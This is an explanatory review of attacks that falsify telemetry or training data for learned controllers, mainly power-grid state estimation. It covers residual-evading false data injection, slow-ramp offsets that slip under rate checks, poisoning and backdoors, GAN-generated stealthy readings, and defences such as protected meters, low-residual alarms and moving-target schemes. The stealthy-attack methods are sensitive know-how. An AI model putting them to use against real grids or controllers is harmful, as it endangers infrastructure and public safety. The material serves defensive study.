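# False and Malicious Telemetry in Machine-Learning Systems: Attacks and Defences

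## How learned controllers use telemetry and where false data can enter

Telemetry is the stream of measurements, logs and event records that a system automatically sends to whatever monitors or controls it. Substations send voltages and power flows to a grid control room, a glucose sensor sends a reading every few minutes to an insulin pump, and a server logs each sign-in. Increasingly, machine-learning models receive this data. A learned controller is a program that uses a model fitted to data to choose actions or inform that choice. Telemetry is usually its only information about the grid, the patient or the server, so anyone who can falsify the telemetry can influence the controller's actions without changing its code.

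Control engineers study what false signals do to a physical process, while researchers in adversarial machine learning study how an attacker can fool a statistical model and how to prevent it. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) notes that the two fields have developed largely separately. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how sabotage of control systems caused power cuts in Ukraine and a deliberate release of sewage in Australia. Neither case involved a learned controller. The evidence on learned controllers comes mostly from mathematics, simulation and standard datasets, with a few testbeds.

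### The control loop

A controlled system is a feedback loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity, and a link (a wire, a radio channel, the internet) carries the measurement to a computer, which usually stores it, checks that it is plausible and passes it to the model. The model's output becomes an action, such as opening a valve or delivering a unit of insulin. The action changes the physical process, which the sensor then measures again.

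Engineers write this down in a few lines. In the notation of Anand and colleagues, slightly simplified:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + v_k, \qquad \tilde{y}_k = y_k + a_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the true state of the system at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action, and $y_k$ is what the sensors measure. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ describe the physics and where the sensors are placed; $w_k$ and $v_k$ are random disturbances and measurement noise. The controller receives $\tilde{y}_k$, which is $y_k$ plus $a_k$, the change an attacker makes between the sensors and the controller. Engineers call this attack false data injection.

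A room heater with one temperature sensor is enough to show the effect. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that every half hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between its own temperature $T$ and the outside air, which stays at 5 °C, and that the heater adds $u$ degrees:

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + 0.1\,(5 - T_k) + u_k$$

The controller has learned the figure 0.1 from past records. At each step it picks the heating that should bring the room to 21 °C. With correct readings, it settles on $u = 1.6$ and the room stays at 21 °C.

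If the sensor now reads 3 °C too high, the next reading is 24 °C and the heater switches off. The room cools to 19.4 °C after half an hour and 18.3 °C after an hour. It stays at 18.3 °C for as long as the offset lasts, because the controller repeats the same wrong calculation every half hour. A constant offset of $d$ degrees leaves the room at $21 - 0.9d$ °C.

The display, meanwhile, shows 21.3. The false reading caused the heater to let the room cool, which brought the reading back almost exactly to its expected value. Someone who watches only the telemetry sees a short spike, then normal readings for the rest of the evening.

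### Where false data can enter

The easiest way to introduce false data is to alter the sensor's physical surroundings. A person who holds a warm lamp beside the thermostat only has to get close to it, and needs no password or knowledge of the software. Similarly, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an attack in which researchers misled a vision classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Every component after the sensor works properly in such an attack, and encryption does not help, because it can establish who sent a reading but not whether the reading is true.

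Altering the sensor itself requires more access. The attacker must handle the device, reach its maintenance interface, or tamper with it before the owner installs it. But the false reading then leaves the sensor with all its usual credentials.

To falsify data on the link, an attacker must be able to intercept and rewrite messages. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) wrote in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* that industrial control systems commonly sent measurements and commands over unprotected channels. Cryptography is the obvious defence, but it can disrupt control systems in ways that hardly affect office networks. Anand and colleagues point out that it can add delays and rounding errors, which can make a control loop unstable.

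Telemetry often passes through a log store between the link and the model. An attacker needs write permission on the database to edit the store directly. But many logs copy in text that outsiders supply, such as the user name in a failed sign-in, so an attacker may be able to plant a false entry without any permissions (log injection).

The last way in is the training archive, the old records from which engineers fit the model. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) acknowledged that an attacker can rarely edit this archive but can often add to it, because organisations gather new training data from places where outsiders can contribute. One of their examples is the honeypot, a decoy computer that collects samples of malicious software for later training. A controller that regularly refits itself to its own telemetry is similarly exposed,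 because a false reading from the surroundings, the sensor or the link later becomes a false training record.

### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack falsifies the inputs of a model already in use. Let $x$ be the true telemetry, $f$ the function from telemetry to action, and $H$ a measure of the harm an action does. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \; H\big(f(x + d)\big)$$

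where $d$ is the falsification and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of falsifications the attacker can get away with. Most of the practical content sits in $\mathcal{D}$. It records which channels the attacker can reach, how far each can move, and which checks the altered input still has to pass. For the thermostat, $\mathcal{D}$ might be every offset up to 3 degrees, and the most harmful choice on a cold night is the full 3.

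A poisoning attack falsifies the data from which engineers train or update the model. Write $S$ for the honest records, $P$ for the attacker's, and $L$ for the error that training minimises:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; H\big(f_{\theta(P)}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta;\, S \cup P)$$

The set $\mathcal{P}$ has the same role as $\mathcal{D}$ above. If the attacker alters old records instead of adding new ones, $P$ replaces part of $S$. Poisoning is harder to compute than evasion because it involves one optimisation inside another. The attacker has to work out how training will respond to the false records before choosing them.

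Suppose falsified records give the heated room's controller a heat-loss figure of 0.05 instead of 0.1. Even though the sensor now reports accurately, the room settles at 20.2 °C instead of 21 °C. If the outside air falls to −10 °C, the room settles at 19.5 °C. The error varies with the weather and persists after the attacker has gone, until someone refits the model to clean data. The effects can be far worse in larger systems. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) describes attacks that alter records so that the controller computed from them makes the physical system unstable.

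In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves only when its input contains a chosen trigger, and later inserts that trigger into the live data. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and live data.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and is able to change. A claim that a defence works means little without one.

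Classifications of attackers by knowledge usually distinguish white-box attackers, who know the model's internals, from black-box attackers, who can only observe or probe it from outside. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They may know the model's architecture but not its parameters, for example. White-box assumptions often seem excessive, but their purpose is to test a system against the worst case, as Vassilev and colleagues explain. Their white-box category also includes adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack around it. They cite one group that circumvented 13 published defences this way.

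Recent black-box methods can fool an image classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the same taxonomy. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack on it and use that attack on the real target. How well the attack transfers depends on the two models. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, crafted inputs against each of six small handwritten-digit classifiers and fed them to the other five; error rates ran from 2% to 87%. Probing a power station may be harder to hide than querying an online service, because each probe may move real machinery in front of an operator.

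Teixeira and colleagues proposed describing attackers of control systems by how much they know about the system's model, how much of its data they can read, and how far they can alter that data or disrupt the system's operation. Knowledge and access are partly interchangeable. A replay attack, in which the attacker records normal readings and later plays them back in place of the real ones, requires no model of the plant, only the ability to read and rewrite the sensor channels. Adding a constant bias to the readings requires limited knowledge of the model and no information about the current state. A covert attack requires full knowledge of the plant, controller and detector, and access to both measurements and commands. Anand and colleagues state that it is provably undetectable under those assumptions. Teixeira and colleagues staged four of their attack scenarios on a wireless testbed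 with four water tanks. They also classified Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly disrupted an industrial control system, as an attack with considerable knowledge of its target and the means to record and manipulate control data.

### Faults and attacks

Sensors drift and break on their own, and engineers have decades of methods for coping with these faults. An attack differs from a fault in that someone chooses the error, but the two can look identical in the equations. Teixeira and colleagues represent physical attacks with the same term that the fault-diagnosis literature uses for malfunctions.

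The difference between random and deliberately chosen changes is clearest in image classification. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes chosen against the particular model brought its accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

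*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why small changes to many inputs can have a large effect on a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the results, and an attacker can shift each input by at most $\epsilon$. If the attacker shifts inputs with positive weights up and inputs with negative weights down, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. With 1,000 inputs and shifts of 0.01, that is $10m$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the total by only about $0.3m$ if the weights are similar in size. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to the same attack. An attacker may therefore be able to mislead a model that reads thousands of meters by changing each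 reading slightly, whereas a controller with one sensor can only be misled by a large change to its reading.

Testing a model with random noise is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed images of handwritten digits, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial inputs. Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial inputs, cut the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, at least against the kind of attack used in training.

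Attackers can also choose the timing of an error. If the thermostat rejects any reading more than 1 degree away from the last, it will reject an offset of 3 degrees applied at once. But if the offset grows by 0.2 degrees every half hour, it reaches 3 degrees after seven and a half hours, the reading stays between 21 and 21.5 °C throughout, and the room ends up at the same 18.3 °C. A worn sensor might drift like this by accident, but an attacker can deliberately keep each change below the limit.

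Real control systems use more discriminating checks, notably the residual test, which raises an alarm when measurements differ too much from the values a physical model implies. Operators set the alarm threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare, and Anand and colleagues define a stealthy attack as any attack that stays at or below that threshold. Attacks that poison training data can avoid detection in a similar way. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes attacks that change the data while preserving the score a detector computes from it. An assessment that considers only small changes to the data can miss such attacks, because a large change may leave the score unchanged.

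### Origins and the NIST taxonomy

Theorists worried about malicious data well before neural networks became useful. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. They trace poisoning to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms.

In 2012 Biggio and colleagues attacked the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. Their attack added one false training point and repeatedly moved it in the direction that most increased the refitted model's errors. They tested it on classifiers trained on 100 examples to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. In the runs they showed, the single added point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the effect of mislabelling one example at random. They assumed that the attacker knew the training data,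 which they conceded is generally unrealistic, and 100 examples is a very small training set.

A year later Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They posed evasion the other way round from the definition above, looking for the smallest change $r$ that makes the model give a chosen wrong label:

$$\min_{r} \; \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

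For every network and sample they tested, researchers found a barely visible change to the input that made the network misclassify it. Goodfellow and colleagues then reduced the search for such changes to a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method, which made adversarial examples quick enough to generate for use in training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows that the theory is still unsettled.

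NIST published its current taxonomy, AI 100-2, in March 2025, and Vassilev and colleagues' edition is still the one on the institute's publication page, with no successor listed. It treats predictive models separately from generative ones, and sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models there are three goals: to make the system unavailable, to make it give wrong outputs (an integrity violation), and to extract private information. Falsified telemetry serves mainly the second, although a controller driven to instability may well stop providing any service. The taxonomy lists six capabilities:

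- control of training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the inputs to the deployed model
- control over the labels of training samples, or the lack of it
- control of the source code
- the ability to query the model

An attacker can control a learned controller's inputs through the surroundings, the sensor or the link, and its training data through the archive. A log store can give control of either. When a language model reads the log, the attack falls under generative AI in the taxonomy, which classes instructions hidden in the data a model reads as indirect prompt injection.

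Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of real attacks on a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. The formal definitions above describe the strongest possible attacker, whom defenders should plan for, but not the typical one.

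### Why control differs from image classification

A controller's action changes its next input, unlike an image classifier's label, so an attacker can use one false input to set up the next. Choi and colleagues analyse this for a self-driving car, which they model as having a few states, such as lane keeping, passing, decelerating and stopped. In each state the attacker has a known probability $\alpha$ of forcing a chosen action; otherwise the car does what it would have done anyway. The attacker wants the car to stop as soon as possible. If one step were enough, this would be ordinary evasion, and if $\alpha$ were always 1, it would be a search for the shortest path. When the attack takes several steps and each attempt can fail, the attacker needs a policy, a rule giving the best false input for every state.

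The most effective false data to show a car that is keeping its lane depends on how easily the attacker can fool the models the car will use later, when slowing down or parking, even though those models play no part in the current decision and may read different sensors. It also depends on how the car is tuned. A cautious car brakes for one phantom obstacle, but a car tuned to keep moving drives around it, so the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes. These results are preliminary and come from a worked example without a vehicle. The model also leaves out attacks that misfire and cause an action that is neither the correct one nor the one the attacker intended.

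Errors can also accumulate. The error in the heated room levels off at 2.7 degrees because the room leaks heat, but a closed water tank has no such leak. If the meter on its inflow reads 1% low, the tank gains slightly more water each hour than the controller accounts for, and the surplus grows until the tank overflows or someone measures the level another way. A falsification can therefore cause damage even when its effect on each decision is too small to notice.

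Defences developed for image classification do not automatically work in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy (here, a function from observations to actions) by trial and error. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, studied attacks that falsify the program's observations but leave the true state intact. They found that naively applied adversarial training is ineffective for many reinforcement learning tasks. Penalising policies whose actions change sharply under small changes in the observation worked considerably better in simulated environments against strong white-box attacks.

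Physical constraints give the defender some advantage. The pixels of a photograph can take almost any values, but a tank cannot empty in a second, and the flows into a pipe junction have to match the flows out. To be plausible, a false reading therefore has to agree with earlier readings and with those from neighbouring sensors. An attacker who controls only some of the sensors may be unable to find harmful false readings that meet these conditions, but one who controls enough of them and knows the equations that relate their readings can falsify the whole set consistently. Attackers on computer networks face similar constraints. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which methods borrowed from image attacks produced network traffic that could not exist.

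## Power grids: false meter readings that pass the consistency test

The control centre of a power grid receives readings from hundreds or thousands of meters. Each reading contains some error, and at any time a few meters are likely to be faulty. A program combines the readings into a state estimate, the best available reconstruction of the voltages and power flows across the grid. Staff use this estimate to decide how much each power station should produce and to work out what would happen if a line or generator failed (contingency analysis).

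A grid has more meters than the estimate needs, so the program can check the readings against each other. Engineers developed this check to find faulty meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows the grid's layout can falsify several readings together so that the check gives exactly the same result as before. They first presented the attack in 2009.

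### State estimation and the residual test

Engineers call a point where lines meet a bus. The voltage at every bus swings back and forth 50 or 60 times a second, and power flows along a line because the swing at one end runs slightly ahead of the swing at the other. The size of that lead, relative to a chosen reference bus, is the voltage angle. In a common approximation, which engineers call the DC model, the flow on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. Every reading is then a weighted sum of the unknown angles, plus an error:

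$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $x$ holds the $n$ unknown angles, $z$ the $m$ readings and $e$ the meter errors. The matrix $H$ depends on which lines connect which buses and on the electrical properties of those lines. The program picks the angles that fit the readings best, giving more weight to precise meters:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{(z_i - H_i x)^2}{\sigma_i^2} = (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W z$$

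where $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of meter $i$ and $W$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1/\sigma_i^2$. This is the weighted least-squares estimate. The residual test then looks at how badly the best fit still misses the readings:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{(z_i - H_i \hat{x})^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the meter errors are independent and normally distributed, $J$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $m - n$ degrees of freedom, the number of readings beyond the minimum needed to determine the angles. The operator picks a tolerable false-alarm rate, such as 5%, finds the threshold that $J$ would exceed that often from these errors alone, and treats any higher $J$ as a sign of bad data.

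Three buses joined in a triangle are enough to try this out. (The numbers are invented.) Bus 0 is the reference, with an angle of zero. Meter 1 measures the flow from bus 1 to bus 2, meter 2 the flow from bus 1 to bus 0, and meter 3 the flow from bus 2 to bus 0. With three identical lines,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The true angles are 0.2 and 0.1, so the flows are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Each meter has a typical error of 0.01, but suppose all three readings happen to be exact at this moment. Three readings and two unknowns leave one degree of freedom, for which the 5% threshold is 3.84. The test therefore only compares $z_1 + z_3$ with $z_2$, which should be equal because the angle differences from bus 1 to bus 2 and from bus 2 to bus 0 add up to the difference from bus 1 to bus 0.

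Now meter 1 breaks and reads 0.3 too high. The readings become (0.4, 0.2, 0.1), which no pair of angles can produce. The best fit, (0.3, 0), misses every reading by 0.1, so $J$ is 300. The alarm goes off, but with only one spare reading the program cannot tell which of the three meters is faulty. In larger grids, the program has enough spare readings to find the faulty meter and drop it.

### How an attacker can shift the estimate without changing the residual

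Suppose the attacker wants to move the estimated angles by some amount $c$, and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_a = (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W (z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The estimate has moved by exactly $c$, and every component of the residual is unchanged. The attack therefore adds nothing to $J$, so lowering the alarm threshold does not help detect it. The false readings differ from the true ones by $Hc$, which is how the readings would have changed if the real angles had moved by $c$. The control centre therefore sees a different but possible state of the grid, with the original meter noise still present.

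In the triangle, an attacker who chooses $c = (0, 0.1)$ adds (−0.1, 0, 0.1) to the readings, which become (0, 0.2, 0.2). Angles of 0.2 and 0.2 fit them perfectly, so $J$ is zero and the two coordinated changes of 0.1 go unnoticed, whereas a single change of 0.3 produced a $J$ of 300. The second angle has moved from 0.1 to 0.2, so the control centre now believes that the line between buses 1 and 2 is idle, when it is carrying 0.1, and that the line from bus 2 to bus 0 is carrying twice its real load.

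Power engineers already knew that several bad readings can make each other look correct, and had developed methods to find them, including statistical tests on groups of suspect meters and searches over combinations of meters. But Liu and colleagues point out that all of these methods first use the size of the residual to decide whether there is any bad data, so they never start searching if the residual is normal. They also prove that, in the DC model, an attacker who controls a suitable set of meters can introduce an error of any size. In practice, the error has to be small enough that neither a person nor another program would flag the result as implausible.

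### How many meters an attacker needs

Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on five standard grid models with 9, 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses. The largest has 1,122 meters. The four smaller models represent parts of an American utility's network in the early 1960s, and an engineering task force built the 300-bus model in 1993. Researchers still use these models because utilities rarely release data about their own grids.

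| Attacker's aim in the 300-bus model | Meters to falsify |
|---|---|
| Any error in the estimate | 4 |
| A chosen error in one angle, other angles free to change | at most 27 |
| A chosen error in one angle, other angles unchanged | fewer than 40, typically about 10 |
| Chosen errors in ten angles, other angles unchanged | 55 to 140 |

Four meters were enough to cause some error in all five models, whatever their size. Most buses connect to only a few others, so the angle at each of them affects only a few readings. The angle at a bus at the end of a single line affects just four: the power entering the grid at that bus and at its neighbour, and the flow metered at each end of the line between them.

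These figures assume that the attacker can choose which meters to falsify. An attacker who gains control of meters at random needs far more. With 30% of the meters, the chance of finding a workable attack was about 60% in the 300-bus model and 10% in the 118-bus model. Finding the smallest set of meters for a targeted attack is computationally hard in general (NP-complete), but an ordinary PC found the four-meter attack on the largest model in about a tenth of a second.

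Access and knowledge are much harder to obtain. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes often because of maintenance and faults and is normally available only inside control centres. Many meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators may notice that something is wrong even when the readings pass the test. The DC model also becomes inaccurate in large grids. An earlier technical report by Liu, Ning and Reiter under the same title warned of possibly catastrophic consequences, but the journal version concludes that the attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

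### Alternating-current grids

In a real grid, power flows depend on products of voltages and on sines and cosines of the voltage angles. The readings therefore follow $z = h(x) + e$, where $h$ is a nonlinear function, and no single matrix $H$ describes the grid under all conditions. An attacker who adds $Hc$, with $H$ calculated for the grid's present condition, leaves a small residual that grows with the size of $c$. The operator might be able to detect the attack from this residual.

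Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, explain geometrically why it does not. In the triangle, every set of three readings is a point in space, and the readings that some pair of angles can produce form a flat plane. $J$ measures the squared distance from that plane, in units of meter error, and adding $Hc$ moves the point parallel to it. In an alternating-current grid the physically possible readings form a curved surface instead, and the residual is again a distance:

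$$r(z) = \min_x \; (z - h(x))^\top R^{-1} (z - h(x))$$

where $R$ is the diagonal matrix of the error variances $\sigma_i^2$. False readings that stay on or near the surface pass the test, however the attacker arrived at them.

An attacker who knows $h$ can calculate the surface. Xiao and Weng show that an attacker can also learn it from past readings with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. (Some detectors use the same kind of network and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is poor.) The attacker slightly alters the compressed numbers and reconstructs readings from them. An ordinary autoencoder is unreliable for this because training it to reproduce real readings doesn't constrain what it produces from altered numbers. The paper gives an example in which the only possible readings are squares. A network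 that compresses by taking the cube root and reconstructs by cubing reproduces every square perfectly, but a negative compressed number produces a negative reading, which is not the square of any real number.

So they built the general form of the power-flow equations into the network. That form is the same for every alternating-current grid, so the network has to learn only the coefficients for a particular grid. They tested the attack on simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses, using real demand records from Pittsburgh, 1,440 sets of readings per grid, and 2% measurement noise. With the alarm set to go off for 5% of genuine readings, 95.1% of the false readings passed the chi-squared test. The test flagged false readings about as often as genuine ones, so an alarm didn't help the operator tell them apart. A learned detector did slightly worse, letting 96.9% of the false readings through.

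When Xiao and Weng made the falsification thirty times larger, the attack's pass rate on the chi-squared test fell from 97.0% to 92.4%. The rate also fell when they trained the network on fewer records, and on the 14-bus grid it dropped sharply when the attacker could alter only a few readings. They shifted every compressed number by the same amount, so the results are little evidence of how well an attacker could produce a particular error. The attacker also needs a long record of readings. Xiao and Weng argue that such records may leak, because utilities increasingly send their data to outside analytics firms.

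### Generated attacks and learned detectors in 2026

Researchers now build programs that generate false readings, partly because detectors that learn from examples need attacks to train on, and real ones are scarce. *GenAI-FDIA* (Razzaque and Hira, 2026) compared 20 such generators on simulated 14- and 30-bus grids. On the 14-bus grid, at least 86.6% of each generator's attacks passed the residual test. Attacks became easier to detect when the generator knew less of the matrix $H$.

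Several generators had a step that forced their output to obey physical constraints, but applied it after the rescaling to a common range that is routine in machine learning. Converting the readings back to real units made them inconsistent again, and on the 30-bus grid the share that passed the consistency test fell from about 55% to under 2%. Replacing each generated attack with the nearest one of the form $Hc$ made all of them pass, as the algebra of 2009 guarantees. This fix requires knowing all of $H$, which is also what makes the original attack difficult.

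*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) assumes a much less privileged attacker. Utilities do not put sensors at every bus, and an intruder is unlikely to control all the existing sensors. The attacker can therefore read and alter only the compromised sensors, and knows neither the grid's layout nor the detector. The attacker uses past readings to estimate how power flows respond to voltages and angles. The altered readings are then made to look like ordinary operation by a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fakes while another learns to tell them from real data.

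They tested the attack on the 300-bus model, using a year of hourly demand from PJM, a large American grid operator, with between 10% and 100% of the sensors compromised. They ran it against ten learned detectors: seven neural networks that use the grid's layout (three of them with added physical checks), a neural network for sequences, and two methods based on decision trees. On average, 84.3% of the false readings evaded detection, and the attack distorted the control centre's estimate of where the load was by 22.3%. It scored 18.7% on a combined measure of stealth and impact, compared with 5.6% for the best of seven earlier attacks.

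The classical tests did about as well as the learned ones. A test of the largest single residual let through 86.0% of the attack's readings, and the chi-squared test let through 83.5%. The chi-squared test flagged the other 16.5%, about three times its normal false-alarm rate, which on hourly readings would mean about four alarms a day instead of one. An operator might dismiss each alarm when investigating it separately, but would notice the increase within a few days by counting them, so a high evasion rate per reading is not enough for an attacker who needs to stay hidden for a week.

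*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) reports that some generated attacks can be detected because their residuals are too small. A generator that minimises squared error learns to produce the average reading for a given situation. It cannot predict each meter's random error, so it leaves most of that error out, and the false readings agree with each other more closely than real ones do. The usual test misses these attacks because it checks only for a large $J$.

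The remedy is to raise an alarm when $J$ is unusually low as well as when it is unusually high. By a rough calculation, this works better in a large grid than in the triangle. The 14-bus grid of Razzaque and Hira has 54 readings and 13 unknown angles, which leaves 41 degrees of freedom, so honest readings give a $J$ between about 25 and 61 in 95% of cases. False readings with only half the meter noise give a $J$ of around 10. In the triangle, which has one degree of freedom, honest readings often give a $J$ close to zero, so a low $J$ is much weaker evidence of false readings.

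In simulations of 14- and 118-bus alternating-current grids, Liu, Wu and Liu detected up to 99% of the readings from three published attacks, while the one-sided test detected at most 5%. Their method needs no examples of attacks, but all three attacks replace the real readings with synthetic ones. The attacks of Xiao and Weng and of Islam and colleagues add a change to the real readings, preserving the meter noise, so the low-$J$ alarm would probably miss them. An attacker who replaces the readings could try to evade the alarm by adding artificial noise. Liu, Wu and Liu place attackers who adapt to their test outside the paper's scope.

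Sometimes a tiny change in the readings is enough to cause a large error in the estimate. Suppose a bus connects to the rest of the grid by a line that carries a hundredth of the usual power for a given angle difference. Moving its estimated angle by 0.1 changes the flow reading by only 0.001, well below a meter error of 0.01. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for such cases. It learns from recent history which combinations of readings hardly ever change, and raises an alarm when they start to change more. This can catch a change that is physically possible but unusual for that grid. In simulations with 14 to 118 buses, it outperformed four other learned detectors. The usual rescaling of each reading, which also caused problems for Razzaque and Hira's generators, can blur the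 distinction the detector relies on, so Li, Xiao and colleagues prepared the data in a way that preserves its physical structure.

### Protected meters

An operator can also put some meters out of the attacker's reach, with locks, guarded sites and authenticated links. Liu and colleagues prove that an attack always exists if the attacker controls more than $m - n$ meters, so the operator must protect at least $n$, one for each unknown angle. In the 300-bus model that is about 300 of the 1,122 meters. The protected meters must also be able to determine all the angles by themselves.

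Protecting any two meters in the triangle blocks every attack of the form $Hc$. If only meter 1 is protected, the attacker can still raise the other two readings by equal amounts. Even with meters 2 and 3 protected, the attacker can falsify meter 1 within the test's tolerance. If the other two readings are exact, meter 1 can be wrong by up to 0.034 before $J$ reaches 3.84, and an error of that size shifts each estimated angle by about 0.011.

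Knowledge about the grid can limit an attacker just as a protected meter does. Bus 2 in the triangle has the same flow coming in as going out, 0.1 each way. If the operator knows that the bus has no generators or customers, the readings (0, 0.2, 0.2) are impossible, because more power leaves the bus than enters it. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to raise or lower all three flows in proportion. Such facts cost nothing to collect, and an intruder on the communication link cannot alter them.

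### Moving-target defence

The operator can defend against this attack by changing $H$, the matrix on which the attacker's calculation depends. Devices installed on a power line can alter its electrical properties, which changes how much power it carries for a given angle difference. An attacker who uses last week's matrix then adds a change to the readings that no longer matches the grid. This is a form of moving-target defence, in which the defender keeps altering the system so that the attacker's information goes out of date.

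Suppose the operator of the triangle secretly adjusts the line from bus 2 to bus 0 so that it carries 20% more power for the same angle difference. The attacker adds (−0.1, 0, 0.1) as before. $J$ is now 1.0 instead of zero, still well below the threshold of 3.84. A 50% adjustment raises $J$ to 4.5, which is enough to catch the attack. Even then, an attacker who moves the first angle instead of the second escapes detection completely, because that attack does not involve the adjusted line.

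Adjusting the other power lines as well would still leave some attacks undetectable. The old matrix and the new one each define a plane of possible readings, and two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space always share a line. Any attack along that line passes the test under both matrices. In general, some undetectable attacks will remain unless there are at least twice as many readings as unknown angles. The larger test grids meet that condition, but the operator must also adjust suitable power lines.

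The defence has a running cost, because operators normally try to arrange flows as cheaply as possible and changing a line's properties redistributes them. In the triangle, the 50% adjustment raises the flow through bus 2 from 0.1 to 0.1125. If that route was already near its limit, the operator has to cut back a cheap generator and run a more expensive one. The control centre also has to update its own copy of $H$ at the same moment. With the old copy, genuine readings from the adjusted triangle would give a $J$ of 4.7 and set off a false alarm. The operator must also keep the settings secret, since an attacker who obtains them, or who can collect enough new readings before the next change, can again create false readings that pass the test.

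*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the sensors' labels instead of changing the lines. A computer near the sensors swaps their identifiers before the readings cross the network, and the control centre swaps them back. An attacker on the network therefore changes the wrong meters' readings. If the labels of meters 2 and 3 in the triangle are swapped, the attack changes the readings by (−0.1, 0.1, 0) and $J$ rises to 133. If the labels of meters 1 and 3 are swapped, it changes them by (0.1, 0, −0.1), which passes the test but moves the second angle the other way. An attack is much less likely to pass by luck with hundreds of meters than with three.

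A program trained by reinforcement learning decides how many sensors to relabel, which ones, and how the control centre should recover the true labels. In simulations with 14, 57 and 118 buses, fewer than 3% of attacks stayed hidden, and detection rates were above 93%. Detection stayed above 92% against a second learning program that observed the defender's settings while attacking. Haider and colleagues also ran the 118-bus version on a hardware testbed with 19 sensors. Each relabelling took less than 18 milliseconds on average, and monitoring was unavailable for about 2.6% of each three-second cycle.

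The control centre can recover the labels quickly if both ends share a secret key. If an attacker steals the key, however, a small amount of shuffling can be worse than none, because the control centre may put the false data back where the attacker wanted it when it unscrambles the readings. The control centre can instead predict each sensor's next reading and match the labels accordingly, which needs no key but takes roughly 60 times as long. An attacker could try the same matching, but the paper argues that there is too little time to do it between readings, and it does not consider attackers who can. That assumption could weaken as hardware gets faster.

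### A learned controller that acts on a false estimate

Today, people usually decide how to adjust the generators based on the state estimate. If a learned controller takes over some of these decisions, a false estimate leads directly to an action. A controller with policy $\pi$ normally takes the action $u = \pi(\hat{x})$, where $\hat{x}$ is the estimated state of the grid. A hidden attack that shifts the estimate by $c$ makes it take the action $\pi(\hat{x} + c)$ instead, which would be correct only if the shifted estimate were true. The attacker can choose $c$ with that action in mind.

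Suppose the line between buses 1 and 2 can safely carry 0.12, and the controller has learned to raise cheap generation at bus 1 until that line is full. A third of any extra power from bus 1 flows along this line. With honest readings the line carries 0.1, so the controller can add 0.06 of generation. The attack (−0.1, 0, 0.1) lowers the line's reading to 0, so the controller adds 0.36 instead. The real flow rises to 0.22, almost twice the limit, while the meter shows 0.12 and $J$ is still zero.

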